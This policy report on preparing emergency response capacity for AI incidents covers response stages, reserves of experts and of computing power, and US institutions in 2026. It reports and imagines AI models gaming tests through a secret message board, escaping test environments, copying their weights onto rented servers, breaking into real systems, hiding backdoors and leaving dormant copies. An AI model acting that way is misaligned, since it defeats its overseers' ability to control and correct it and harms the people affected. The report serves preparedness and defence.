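# Building Emergency Response Capacity for AI Incidents Before a Crisis

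## What preparing for an AI emergency in advance means

Preparing for an AI emergency in advance means assembling the people, equipment, plans and legal authority needed to deal with a dangerous AI event before a large one occurs. Governments routinely do this for floods, epidemics and bank failures, but the field is very young for AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) dates the most relevant work to the year before he wrote. He finds that most of the literature deals with preventing a disaster, and very little with what to do once a system is running outside human control.

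Suppose a company is testing an unreleased AI model, and during a test the model reaches the open internet, rents servers from a cloud provider under an invented name, and copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto them. The copy now runs on machines that the developer cannot switch off. No one has disclosed an escape like this. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counts full escape as hypothetical, though AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) have already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems.

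An AI developer should notice an emergency involving its own models, but it might not. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of its models had set up a secret message board for cheating on a test, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). A cloud provider might not notice either, because an AI renting its servers would look like any new paying customer.

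It is also unclear who would be in charge. In the United States, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology, and that one of its vice chairs still has to build the system through which developers would warn the government of breaches. The Justice Department added its own task force in November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, none of which would be behind a model that escaped unprompted.

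The cloud company can presumably close an account under its own terms of service once someone tells it which one. It is much less clear whether an official could order it to do so that same night. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, says that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Super Intelligence Force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting.

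### Incidents and emergencies

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside its operator's instructions. An AI emergency is an incident that is too fast or too large for the developer and ordinary agencies to handle.

Official usage is narrower in places. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes their central term, the "SI control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an attacker plants hidden instructions in text that the agent reads, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the event falls outside the term. *AI Incident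 Management*, a NIST presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), instead separates attacks on an AI system from harm that comes from its misuse or malfunction. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights has attacked an AI system, but under the broad definition above, the theft becomes an AI incident only when the stolen model does harm or nearly does.

The definition of an emergency deliberately omits a damage figure. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the bar for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage, in line with California's law on advanced AI and the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan. But nobody can count the damage until it is done, so that figure is little help to an official deciding during an incident whether to alert the minister. Because the definition depends on capacity to respond, the same event can be an emergency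 in a small country and manageable in a large one. However, the definition lacks a usable threshold. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for one in developers' published safety frameworks and found no clear point at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

These writers worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition, which also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The model on its rented servers meets the looser definition immediately, but it meets the stricter one only if closing the account doesn't stop the model.

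### Response, prevention and reporting

Response capacity consists of the people, equipment, plans and legal authority needed to detect, contain and recover from an emergency. Prevention means stopping the event from happening. In the case above, prevention would have been a test environment with no route to the internet. The October practices include something close to that. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes a strict list of permitted network connections and particular attention to any channel through which someone or something could copy the weights.

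Prevention and preparedness partly overlap. An engineer installs a shutdown switch before an incident, for example, and someone presses it during one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, a 2025 paper on a method from safety engineering, proposes that companies could give governments the failure scenarios they work out for prevention, and officials could turn them into response plans and exercises. Still, prevention and preparedness compete for funding and rest on conflicting assumptions. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and asks for controls that limit damage alongside those that prevent it.

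General resilience is also different, because it reduces the harm from a disaster whatever its cause. It means having spare power lines and stocks of food and medicine.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes reporting an incident from responding to it. A company reports to an authority after the event, within a fixed window, while response happens in real time and involves everyone affected. The slides warn against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond, and The Future Society raises the same concern about the reporting laws that California, New York and the EU have passed. If a regulator learns on the fifteenth day that a model copied itself to rented servers, it has lost two weeks in which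 it could have responded.

### The five stages of a response

NIST's older guide to computer-security incidents starts with preparation, followed by detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, and finally lessons learned. That order suits a firm defending its own network, since it already owns the machines and employs the staff. An emergency is by definition more than the developer can handle, so getting permission and moving people and equipment into place, which are quick for a firm, become slow. A public response therefore has five stages: detect, attribute, authorise, mobilise and act.

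Somebody has to detect that something is wrong. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies mainly on tests before release and on developers monitoring their own systems, with few outside checks. The October practices suggest planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds.

Responders next have to attribute the incident by establishing whether an AI system caused it, whose system it is, and whether a person is directing it. Microsoft's workplace services went down worldwide on 12 November 2026, and US aviation authorities stopped departures across the country the next day. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that officials and the company found no evidence of AI involvement in either failure. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration was able to say so within a day, but explaining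 the actual cause took longer. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports that he gave Congress the fullest account, a badly installed router, nearly three weeks after the event. The day after that testimony, the transportation secretary accused the contractor of failing to hand over network logs, which the contractor disputed. Getting logs from another organization raises legal questions as well as technical ones.

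**Authorising** a response means that someone with the standing to do so decides what responders may do. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, expect a real threat to unfold in hours, and want Congress to write the conditions and the authority for a response into law beforehand. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher would go further and use automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. The decision to act is then in effect made when engineers install them. For a system that actively works to escape control, he wants deliberate, stepwise escalation, which needs a person to approve each step.

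**Mobilising** means getting people, machines and access codes to where they are needed. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to help bring AI into incident-response teams' equipment, including "fly-away kits", the portable gear teams carry to a victim's site.

**Act.** Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which cuts the system off from the data centres, networks and power it runs on, and neutralisation, which removes it. Lifting containment too early risks restarting the emergency, because dormant copies may remain on other machines. Wasinger and Yang note that cutting grid power will not stop a data centre with its own generators.

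Teams, legal powers and compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems) serve different purposes at each stage.

| Stage | Response teams | Compute | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Read alerts and compare cases across companies | Runs monitoring models over logs | Oblige companies to report and to keep records |
| Attribute | Examine weights, logs and payment trails | Reruns the suspect model; checks findings with unrelated models | Compel a provider to hand over records |
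| Authorise | Advise the official who decides | Little or nothing | Settle who may order what, and when |
| Mobilise | Travel, gain access, relieve the first shift | Moves from ordinary customers to responders | Release staff and override contracts |
| Act | Contain, remove copies, restore services | Runs defensive AI systems | Order a shutdown or cut a network link |

Since the delays add up, the slowest stage has the most effect on total response time. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in July 2026 and that went undetected for 72 days. If a response team then needed two days to deploy, funding that cut deployment to two hours would shorten the total by less than 3%. If detection took ten minutes, the same improvement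 would shorten the total by more than 95%. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried about the second kind of case, in which agents fail faster than human responders can react.

### Standing, reserve and dormant capacity

Standing capacity is staffed and running all the time. Examples include a monitoring desk with a night shift and a government cluster of chips used only for emergency work and practice. It costs the most, because salaries and electricity have to be paid for even when there is no emergency. It is also the fastest form, and the only one that can do much to detect incidents, because a reserve is called up only after someone has noticed a problem.

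Reserve capacity consists of people or equipment that do other work in normal times but are committed by agreement to switch to emergency work when called. A university researcher might sign up for two weeks' service a year, or a cloud company might sell chips to ordinary customers on condition that the government can take them back at short notice. A retainer costs much less than a full-time salary, but reserves take longer to deploy, perhaps hours for chips and a day or more for people. Keeping them ready requires drills, renewed security clearances and a recently checked phone list.

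A dormant power is a legal power that has already been enacted but that officials can use only after a stated trigger. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that activates a plan, a team or a power. Wasinger and Yang propose one such power, a shutdown authority that would require independent verification of an imminent threat, followed by review by the courts and Congress and automatic expiry. A dormant power costs almost nothing to keep in law and takes effect as soon as someone signs an order, but it needs people and equipment to carry it out. Officials would have to know which building to shut, for example, and The Future Society says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Most of the upkeep of a dormant power therefore goes to those people and that equipment, and a legislature that enacts the power without providing for them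 gains less ability to respond than it thinks.

### Three kinds of public mandate

"Public mandate" covers three kinds of support: a law, a budget, and demand from voters. Each can exist without the others. A parliament can create a duty without funding anyone to perform it. A ministry can also pay for a team out of general funds without a statute, but the next minister can then spend that money on something else.

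The Super Intelligence Force has the president's backing but no authorising act of Congress. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Clayton claims a third kind of mandate, from the public. In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said the public wants to know that the government is policing the companies. He may be right, but support for policing companies does not necessarily extend to paying for a reserve of forensic specialists. Nor do the nationwide protests of July 2026 that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #78* show support for such a reserve, since they were against data centres.

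### Before a crisis is visible

In 2023, "before a crisis" could still mean before any incident. By late 2026 it no longer can, because AI agents have broken into real systems, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. The TechRadar piece counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. In July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly cautions against reading that as a failure rate for products on sale, because the testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The testers found no resulting harm.

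By early December 2026, no publicly recorded AI incident had caused damage close to the billions of dollars that would count as a catastrophe. The biggest technical disruption in the United States that autumn, which led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days, was caused by a router.

How close this is to an emergency depends on what one thinks the small cases predict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes five warning levels, from isolated incidents to widespread harm with failed control mechanisms. The situation in late 2026 is hard to place on this scale. Most of the cases came from training and testing, which suggests a low level because the scale counts incidents in products people use. But a secret message board looks much like the "strategic concealment" listed at level four.

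Some people who want to act now propose response teams with a reserve of experts, while others propose a reserve of compute or emergency powers of the kind Wasinger and Yang describe. Still others would put the money into prevention or general resilience. Gruetzemacher, who also wants response plans, considers general resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. These groups disagree about four things. The first is what to prepare for, since the only examples are small and the feared event may not resemble any of them. The second is whether a plan can outlast its sponsors if voters never ask for it. The third is how fast prepared capacity loses its value, since a team's tools and training can be out of date within a year or so. The fourth is whether preparation makes the later response any faster, or whether officials in a real emergency ignore the plan and improvise.

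## The case for response teams and a reserve of experts

The argument for a reserve of experts is that the US government has to recruit and clear people before an emergency. Most people who understand advanced AI systems work outside government. Hiring an outsider and clearing them to see secret material takes months, and an emergency may leave only days or weeks. The fullest version of this argument is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues at that institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Cambridge ERA.

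There is good evidence that the expertise is mostly outside government. When the study came out in late 2025, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had just over 20 staff, while the leading AI companies employed hundreds of safety and security researchers. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but some soon left. *Certified Safe* (2024) puts the share of people with AI doctorates who work in government at about 5%, compared with around 9% for all doctorates, though the AI figure dates from 2020. One interviewee told the study's team that understaffing was less acute at the national laboratories.

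The government would struggle to hire such experts permanently because top researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries stop at six figures. Permanent staff would also lose touch with the newest models, because companies build them.

The claim that hiring takes months is also well supported. The Institute for Law & AI examined only the fastest hiring routes, which skip the usual competition between candidates, and found that even these take three to six months on average. A secret-level clearance takes several months, and access to the most restricted intelligence can take more than a year. If an agency first approached an expert on the day an emergency began, the expert would typically start work about 90 days later at the earliest.

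The claim about days is weaker, because there has not yet been an AI emergency to measure. If a threat unfolds in hours, as Wasinger and Yang expect, reservists will miss the start, and permanent staff or automatic controls will have to contain it at first. Ordinary hiring would nearly keep up with an emergency that lasted half a year. A reserve is most useful in emergencies between these lengths, and in the slower work that follows a fast start, such as hunting for dormant copies or checking whether other systems have the same fault.

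### Seven imagined crises

To show what the experts would do, the study describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years.

| Field | What goes wrong | What the AI experts would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A company's model works out secret facts about US spy satellites from public sources | Establish what leaked, and check other models for the same problem |
| Defence | A military warning system raises alerts on bad data and skips the required check by two analysts | Find the cause and restore human control |
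| Cyber | A foreign state has hidden a backdoor in a model that helps run critical infrastructure | Look for the backdoor and design a manual override while the service keeps running |
| Cyber | An American espionage agent breaks out of a test and spreads across networks | Develop ways to recognise its copies, so that authorities can cut them off |
| Biological | Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design | Assess the danger and tighten security at other companies |
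| Biological | An attacker tricks a model into helping create a new pathogen, and releases it | Trace which models helped, and close the gap in their safeguards |
| Chemical | A drug-discovery agent designs a poison and looks for people to put it in a reservoir | Shut the agent down and look for others like it |

The infrastructure scenario best shows why officials would want specialists. A group of regional grid operators uses a model to defend the power network against cyberattacks. Staff notice odd fluctuations in the power flow while the model keeps reporting no problems, and it has stopped flagging a type of probe it used to catch. Leaving it running may help an attacker, but switching it off would mean relying on a patchwork of older systems a week after a foreign adversary invaded an American ally. The operators' cybersecurity team finds no malware, since the suspected backdoor is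 inside the model itself, and few grid operators employ anyone who can examine it. Even experts may not be able to remove the backdoor with certainty, so they also plan to replace the whole system.

However, the seven crises cannot show how often an emergency would need such people, because the team asked practitioners for ideas and then kept only scenarios in which AI specialists working with the government could add substantial value. The team would probably have excluded a crisis that a cloud provider could end by closing one account. It assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and acknowledged that the real crisis may fall outside all seven, which it gave as a reason to recruit a broad mix of people.

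That mix has eight categories:

- foundational safety research
- model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
- interactions between several AI agents
- engineering and hardware
- defence of models against attack
- security of AI applications
- data forensics
- risk governance

The study also lists the categories of experts that would be needed in each of the seven crises. Evaluators and red-teamers are listed for all seven, and safety researchers for six. Risk governance is listed once. Application security is never listed, even though it covers users tricking a model past its safeguards, which is how one of the crises starts. An agency that could afford only a small reserve should therefore start with evaluators.

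### Ways into government

The Institute for Law & AI picked out three hiring routes as the most useful, and looked at contracts as an alternative.

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The expert's home institution can share the cost | Excludes staff of for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to company staff | Appointees may not do work that regular employees already do |
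| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of tasks | No cost-sharing |
| Contract | Looser conflict-of-interest rules, and fast to scale up once in place | Large contracts with several suppliers take a long time to set up |

All three hiring routes allow intermittent work, so an agency could hire and clear an evaluator now and call her only when it needs her. It could do the same with contractors by keeping them on retainer under "zero-hour" contracts.

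A National AI Reserve Corps would put such people in a single pool, with common training and job protection. The study makes six recommendations, including faster clearances and a new hiring authority, and describes the corps as the only one that might close the gap by itself. The idea predates the current worry about runaway agents. The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps* reports that a national commission on AI called for a civilian digital reserve, modelled on the military one, in its 2021 final report.

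### From recruitment to call-up

Agencies would first list the AI specialists they already have, then recruit to fill the gaps. They would need recruiters who can judge technical skill, because many hiring managers can't and some good independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree. They would also lose many candidates because clearances generally require US citizenship, and most people with AI doctorates in the United States are foreign-born. Some of the work may not need a clearance, though. A private company's logs are commercially sensitive but not classified, so a second tier of reservists without clearances could presumably examine them.

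Advance preparation saves the most time on security clearances, because the background check is done before a crisis, even though it takes just as long. The study recommends that agencies accept each other's clearances and be more lenient about past drug use, which disqualifies or delays some candidates from Silicon Valley.

Reservists would hold regular training exercises together. Interviewees stressed that very few people are experts in both AI and a second field such as biology, and learning each other's vocabulary usually takes specialists from two fields longer than a crisis lasts.

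Someone has to decide when to call up the experts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that officials set triggers in advance, but Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks offer no clear threshold that officials could adopt. Without a trigger, an official may wait for certainty and lose the days saved by clearing experts early.

Reservists would become Special Government Employees, a status for people who serve only limited periods each year. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. The government still could not match company salaries, but most people can accept two weeks of lower pay more easily than a career of it. That is probably the best reason to think a reserve could attract people whom ordinary government jobs do not.

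The study suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. Wherever it is housed, it will need permanent staff. Temporary recruits are poorly placed to lead teams or manage projects, according to the interviews. A centre with twenty-odd employees could also hardly brief and supervise a hundred newcomers in a week.

### Permanent units and company plans

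Other proposals prioritize permanent staff. Wasil and colleagues want a government unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities, coordinates departments and alerts national security advisers. They would add a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with developers' employees, and auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In their loss-of-control scenario, employees worry about what a new model can do but don't know whom in government to tell, so a reserve couldn't help at that point because nobody would have called it.

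Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, assign much of the work to developers. They want companies to write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. They also say that containing a system that has escaped control requires advances in technical safety research, which is a problem for every kind of response team. A reserve can give the government the best existing methods, but calling up more experts may not help much if no one knows how to contain a particular system.

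*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends making CAISSI the lead agency for AI risks and funding it properly. It also recommends bringing AI companies into the government's existing response playbooks, holding regular exercises with them, and reviewing each incident afterwards. Its nine recommendations do not include a reserve of experts. The reasons it gives are partly commercial. It argues that a badly handled disaster could set American AI back for years, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power.

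These designs mostly complement each other, but a government with money for only one should build the permanent unit. Somebody has to notice the emergency, decide to call the reservists and give them work, and without a permanent unit the reservists may never hear that anything has happened. A small unit with no reserve can at least call a few university researchers, though they might not be able to help.

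### What exists so far

The United States has parts of this in place, but the published parts are mostly guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to add AI to their existing incident-response doctrine. NIST took this up at a workshop in May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon announced separate work on attacks and on misuse or malfunction. In their slides, they still asked whether AI incidents differ from others and whether existing guidance is enough.

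The ten practices of October 2026 are the most detailed result. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI developed them with the NSA's AI security centre and CISA, and that NIST counts them as progress on the Action Plan. Besides the "control incident", they define a near-miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to National Law Review, they ask developers to:

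- score incidents by severity and hold drills
- shut down a misbehaving agent automatically and pause similar ones
- keep model weights, logs and even the actions that controls blocked
- replay the incident against the new controls before restarting
- avoid fixes during training that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect

The instruction to keep evidence would matter most to a reserve, since a team that arrives on the third day can examine only what the developer has saved. At the NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, argued that each organisation should also map its data flows and write down in advance what it can isolate without breaking its own operations. He said teams respond well because they did this work "when it was boring", not because they are faster. He speaks for a vendor, but reservists would certainly struggle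 in a company that cannot tell them which machines are safe to switch off.

The October practices are voluntary, though, and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents. Under them, the developer responds to the incident. The government becomes involved when companies make their legally required reports, after which they may share further details with CAISSI and the NSA. This arrangement is reasonable for an incident but not for an emergency.

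The closest thing to an official reserve is a White House instruction to start creating one. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the federal personnel office 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Under that wording, the office could meet the 3 October deadline without recruiting anyone. The reserve is to help "as needed" with national security issues, which leaves open when it would be called on.

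Its remit is also unclear. The memorandum defines AI incident response as dealing with "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks, and then never uses the term again in its published text. A model that copies itself to rented servers may show no drop in performance. A lawyer could call the escape a malfunction, or call the copied weights spillage, but officials shouldn't have to settle that question during an incident.

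In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the reserve but points out that Congress has neither funded it nor established it in law. The group wants Congress to use the annual defence bill to create a reserve of experts who already have security clearances. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, asks Congress for a part-time "Tech Force Reserve" and blames the shortage of experts on pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares. So the basic idea has supporters in more than one political camp. The Super Intelligence Force could decide who calls up the reserve and for what.

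Other countries do not seem to be far ahead. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, used public documents to assess 24 countries as of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared institutionally, but fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The report lists emergency response and cross-border exercises among the clearest gaps. It leaves out military uses of AI and does not rank countries. The EU's reporting law and the UK AI Security Institute's model testing would help a response team, but neither is a response team. Japan AISI's guidance for organisations warns that those unable to tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more of their systems than necessary. Expert help would be valuable in such cases even if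 it only showed which systems could safely stay on.

### Reservists from the company under investigation

Suppose the model on the rented servers came from a company that employs twenty reservists. They know the model better than anyone else the government could call. But they probably own shares in the company and will return to work there afterwards, and their findings may decide whether the company has to pay for the damage.

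Officials with a conflict of interest must usually sell their shares or stay off the case, but few people will sell shares for two weeks of service. The Institute for Law & AI points out that experts could instead serve as Special Government Employees, who face lighter conflict-of-interest rules, or as contractors, to whom the rules apply differently. It adds that short service leaves fewer chances to act on a conflict. That argument is weak for an investigation, because one finding in the first week could settle who takes the blame, for example if it attributes the escape to an outside hacker rather than the company's carelessness.

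Reservists from a rival company would have no reason to protect the developer, but they too would have a conflict of interest because they would be reading a competitor's weights and logs.

Dividing the work would be better. The company's own staff can answer questions and operate its systems as employees, without joining the reserve. Investigators can come from universities, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND. The research centres are the easiest to call because many of their staff already have clearances and their government contracts are in place, but according to the study, they cannot supply enough people alone. Reservists from companies can help more freely with containment, because others can check the result more easily. Under the October practices, developers should similarly check key facts with models from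 outside the family that caused the incident.

### Whether employers would let people go

The study acknowledges that employers may refuse to lend experts just when a crisis makes them most valuable. The comparison with military reserves is misleading here, because a war does not usually create more work at the bank for a clerk who is called up. In an AI emergency, every developer would want its evaluators to check its own models for the same fault. A medical reserve in an epidemic is a closer comparison, since the nurses it calls up are already busy on full wards.

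The shortage would be worst in the largest emergencies. For example, a reserve of 120 people might have 20 from each of four developers and 40 from elsewhere. If a fault affected one developer, the reserve would lose 20 people. If all four had the same fault, it could lose 80 and be left with 40.

Job protection helps a reservist who wants to go, but does little for one who thinks she is more useful at her own desk. She may be right, since she can help shut down a copy of an AI system just as effectively from her company's office. The case for moving her is much stronger when the crisis is at an organisation with few AI specialists of its own. In four of the study's seven crises, the system belongs to the military, an intelligence agency, an infrastructure operator or a drug company rather than an AI company. A reserve designed mainly to help such organisations would take fewer people away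 from where they are needed and face fewer conflicts of interest.

The study recommends adding crisis clauses to future government contracts, so that suppliers agree before a crisis to release staff and know what they will be paid. Agencies would also need a shared register, because several of them may be counting on the same few specialists with security clearance. The reserve could cap the number of people it takes from any one employer, and ask each employer every year to name who would go and who would have to stay.

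## The case for a reserve of computing power

Reservists responding to an emergency need computers to work on. A grid operator or a drug company is unlikely to own the chips needed to run a large AI model, and it may not be able to rent thousands of them overnight. The argument for a compute reserve is that the government should settle who will supply the chips, and on what terms, before an emergency.

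*National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) is a detailed plan for such a reserve from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Its examples of crises are hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble. The plan discusses AI as a tool for responders, not as the source of the emergency, so applying the plan to a runaway model takes some inference.

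### What responders would do with the chips

Finding and patching software flaws is the use closest to the published plan, since the National Science and Technology Council lists cybersecurity among the most important jobs for a reserve. The council doesn't describe the work, but defenders would presumably use AI models to search the software that an escaped system is attacking, hoping to find the flaws before it does.

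The council also lists simulating and protecting critical infrastructure. Engineers could, for example, simulate what happens to a power network when they switch off the model that helps to run it. The reserve might also keep essential services running, though this is an inference that goes beyond the council's list. For example, it could run an older model to take over a hospital's work after officials shut down the newer one.

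Analysing logs and testing a suspect model also require inference. A large group of agents can leave more logs than investigators can read in a week, and AI models could sort them in parallel. Extra computing power may help testing even more. Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment once in every 1,000 runs, and each run occupies eight chips for an hour. Testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Those runs would take twelve and a half days on 80 chips, or three hours on 8,000.

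### The COVID-19 consortium

The idea of a reserve came out of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free use of supercomputers starting in March 2020. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped run the consortium, recount its history in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*.

On 11 and 12 March, IBM and other organisations with supercomputers began discussing how to help against the virus. Agencies, universities and companies were already offering machines, but separately. Dario Gil, the head of IBM's research division, took the idea of a joint effort to the White House on 17 March. By 22 March the organisers had a working system for research proposals, and President Trump announced the consortium that day. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started two days later.

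The organisers saved time by borrowing the proposal system of XSEDE, a National Science Foundation project that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for supercomputer time. They also did without formal legal agreements; members instead declared that they would offer their machines for free, at their own risk and without liability to one another. Each researcher still had to sign an agreement with the owner of the machine. The organisers expected this to be slow, but the owners gave it priority and it typically took a day or two.

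The founding members of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, two universities and the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories had two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Together the founders offered over 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). By 15 May the Department of Energy counted 50 active projects. Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reported more than 65 in July, when Japan's Fugaku, by then the world's fastest supercomputer, joined. The consortium eventually had 43 members, more than 600 petaflops and over 50,000 graphics chips, the type that also runs AI models.

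The consortium supported more than 115 projects. *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), by IDA, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, mentions work on possible drug therapies, air-flow simulations and models of hospital use. The number of projects shows that researchers wanted the machines, but not how much sooner patients benefited. Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the consortium at the White House, recalls in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* that proposals had to promise an impact within six months. Although that is quick for medical research, it would be far too slow for responding to an escaped model.

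Owners diverted machines from the scientists who usually used them, so those scientists' projects had to wait, and staff took on a lot of extra work. The National Science and Technology Council worried that such delays could harm the country's long-term competitiveness, though it gave no figure for the lost computing time.

The most important lesson for an AI emergency is that, without formal agreements, the consortium could support only open, publishable research. The council therefore considered this model inadequate for cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and defence. An investigator who needed to run a developer's secret weights would have had the same problem. The council also regretted that the organisers had not worked earlier with health and disaster agencies, and concluded that computers are of little use without experts, software and data.

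### The 2021 blueprint

The council compared its proposed reserve to the US Merchant Marine, the civilian ships and sailors that the military can call on in wartime. *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, an opinion piece in Scientific American by people behind the consortium, likened the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The Merchant Marine is the better comparison because unused computing time, unlike oil, can't be stored.

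Under the blueprint, government, universities, companies and nonprofits would supply machines, data and expertise. A programme office would run the reserve, and a separate federal body would oversee it. In normal times the office would sign agreements with suppliers, write the triggers and hold at least one exercise a year. A call-up would then go roughly like this:

1. The programme office starts the approval process, and the oversight body activates the reserve.
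2. Researchers submit proposals that set out their readiness, the expected impact and the resources they need.
3. The office and the suppliers rank the proposals and match each one to a suitable machine.
4. The suppliers release the machines on the terms they agreed beforehand, and support staff help the researchers to get started.
5. The office tracks the work, returns the machines to normal use afterwards and records the lessons.

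The office could also request activation for a crisis that fits none of the triggers, which would help with an unfamiliar AI emergency. However, users would have to plan to release their data and code to the public, which makes sense for a model of disease spread but not for a tool that finds unpatched flaws. The council wanted the reserve to handle sensitive work, so the reserve would presumably have needed separate terms for that work.

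The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software to connect the machines another $2 million. Extra computing capacity would cost 20% of what an agency already invests in computing each year. An agency that invests $300 million would pay $60 million, fifteen times the cost of the office and software together.

### What became of the reserve

Progress after the blueprint was slow. In *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)* (July 2022), Parashar, who had helped to write the blueprint, listed exercises, workshops and closer study of the details as next steps. A pilot office followed at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The office's first programme manager was to develop and carry out a plan for its structures, policies and processes, according to NITRD's profile of her, *Ann Schwartz*.

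On 21 August 2024, twenty experts, most of them from government, met for a tabletop exercise about a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". The participants had not settled how large a crisis should activate it, or whether it should support operations, such as planning evacuation routes, as well as research. Tracing an escaped model is operational work, so a reserve for research alone would be of limited use in an AI emergency.

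The exercise also showed why agreements matter. Cohen and Patel found that agencies can solve the technical problems of sharing machines fairly quickly, but getting the legal authority to share them can take months, even in a crisis, and may require action by Congress or the president.

The DECIDE workshop (2025), a March meeting of researchers, officials and companies, still found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve. NITRD's page for the pilot office lists no later activity and gives no budget. The listed members include the Defense and Energy departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, but not the cybersecurity agency CISA, although CISA had sent in ideas for the blueprint. It is unclear whether the office was still active in late 2026, or whether it ever signed an agreement with a supplier.

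### Three ways to hold a reserve

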